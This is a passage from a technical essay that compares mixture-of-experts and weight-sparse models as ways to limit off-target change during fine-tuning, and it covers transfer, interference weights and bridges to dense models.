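This economic pressure partly favors separation, because developers would want to run only a small share of the experts anyway. If a router picked $k$ of $E$ experts at random and weighted them equally, the overlap factor in the off-target ratio would average $k/E$, or about 0.03 for an MoE that runs 3.1% of its experts.

Developers spread the experts over many chips, and if one expert receives most of the tokens, the other chips sit idle. Load balancing prevents this, but it can also undo some of the separation by topic.

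Shared experts are easier to give up, because Tian and colleagues found that they had only a secondary effect on efficiency. Leaving them out would remove one source of off-target change and require little extra compute, although the attention layers would still be shared.

An MoE loses its advantage over a dense model when both have the same total number of parameters. When Chaudhari and colleagues compared toy models matched in this way, the dense model had the lower loss at every level of feature rarity, by about 0.03 to 0.08. The gap narrowed as the number of experts rose from 4 to 20.

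More experts may help because the router can combine them in more ways. The toy MoE with 4 experts activated one at a time, so it had 4 options. The 10-expert model activated two, giving 45 combinations, and the 20-expert model activated five, giving 15,504. All three had only four or five hidden dimensions active at once, but smaller experts let the router match those dimensions more closely to the features present. Since the number of active experts rose along with the total, the experiment can't separate their effects.

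### Losing wanted transfer

The off-target ratio includes both harmful and useful changes. Suppose a developer trains a model to admit uncertainty in its answers about code. If the ratio between code and medicine is 0.5, the model's medical answers get half the improvement without any medical data. If the ratio is 0, the developer has to collect medical examples too, and then legal and financial ones.

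The dense comparison models in *FlexOlmo* show that sharing can help or harm performance in other domains. Training the whole model on mathematics made it better at code but much worse at news writing. Any method that blocked all change outside mathematics would have prevented both the gain and the loss.

In Morrison and colleagues' modular model, upgrading the mathematics expert barely changed performance in any other area, including code. This fits the idea that separate experts prevent transfer, but the result is hard to compare with the dense model's. The dense model had almost no coding ability at first, so it had much more to gain, and the modular model was at a later stage of training. Separate training also doesn't rule out transfer, because a router can send code to the mathematics expert when that helps.

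Sharing also lets a network store far more connections than it has weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measures this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Writing out every direct link between the model's tokens, positions, features and possible outputs separately took about 331 million numbers, more than 100 per parameter. Training can't adjust so many links independently, so changing one usually changes others.

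Some links are clearly accidents of this compression. For example, the strongest direct link from the token "IN" made "utions" more likely to come next, although "utions" never followed "IN" in the training data. Most links have little effect on the loss. Deleting the least effective 70% raised it by only 0.01, and deleting 85% raised it by 0.1.

But 15% of 331 million is still about 50 million links, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model, and the loss had already risen noticeably. The researchers found more helpful links than original parameters, so a network that gave each helpful link its own weight would have to be much larger, at least with this choice of features. They suspect that better features would need fewer links. The experiment measures storage and doesn't test transfer, but it suggests that removing interference alone would not make the network small.

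The sparsity constraints in these models don't directly distinguish accidental links from links that help the model generalize. They limit the number of connections or active neurons, and training determines which sharing remains.

### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to bring some of the benefit of sparse weights to an existing dense model. They trained a weight-sparse model alongside it and connected the two with bridges, one before each attention or feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates them back.

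Besides predicting text, the sparse model and the bridges have to meet two requirements:

1. The translated activations should be close to the other model's real ones.
2. If a computation starts in one model and crosses a bridge to finish in the other, the final prediction should match the dense model's. Training covers only computations that cross once, because the number of possible mixtures doubles with every added part.

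The researchers tested this on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they found a position in the residual stream that tracks whether a string opened with a single or double quote. They changed its value, translated the change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar edit made it more likely to predict a colon after "return True", as if the line were "while True", but this effect was weaker.

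Bridges still require training a sparse model, which is inefficient. Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by training the sparse model only on text about one important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* provides open code that trains bridges about three times as fast, but this speedup is small compared with a factor of 100. Gao and colleagues chose the positions to edit from pruned circuits. A node's role in a pruned circuit can differ from its role in the full sparse model, so a developer should check each position in the full model before relying on it.

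A bridge would do less than a sparse model to limit off-target change. The dense model's features still share weights as much as before, so the effects of fine-tuning spread just as far. Editing activations through the bridge avoids fine-tuning but, like other steering, also affects features with overlapping directions. Bridges might be more useful for diagnosis. A developer could fine-tune the dense model, use the bridges to translate its new activations into the sparse model's, and look for unexpected changes in the sparse model's features. This would work only if the bridges stayed accurate after fine-tuning, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

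Another compromise is to make only part of the network sparse. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes the sparse model trained on English stories as a sparse core with a dense output layer. This design loses less predictive ability than a fully sparse network. But every task uses the output layer, so a developer would probably have to freeze it during fine-tuning to keep updates from spreading there.

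Gao and colleagues are also interested in MoEs whose experts have sparse weights. They expect that such a model could have more nonzero weights in total before its features became entangled, because only some experts run on each token. It might also take less compute to run, though the problem of scattered zeros would remain inside each expert.

If the aim is only to limit off-target change, and not to understand the model, restricting the update is currently a much better trade-off. Sparse memory fine-tuning greatly reduced forgetting in an already trained dense model, though it also produced smaller gains on the new task. Weight-sparse pretraining would have to provide much stronger protection to justify 100 times the compute.
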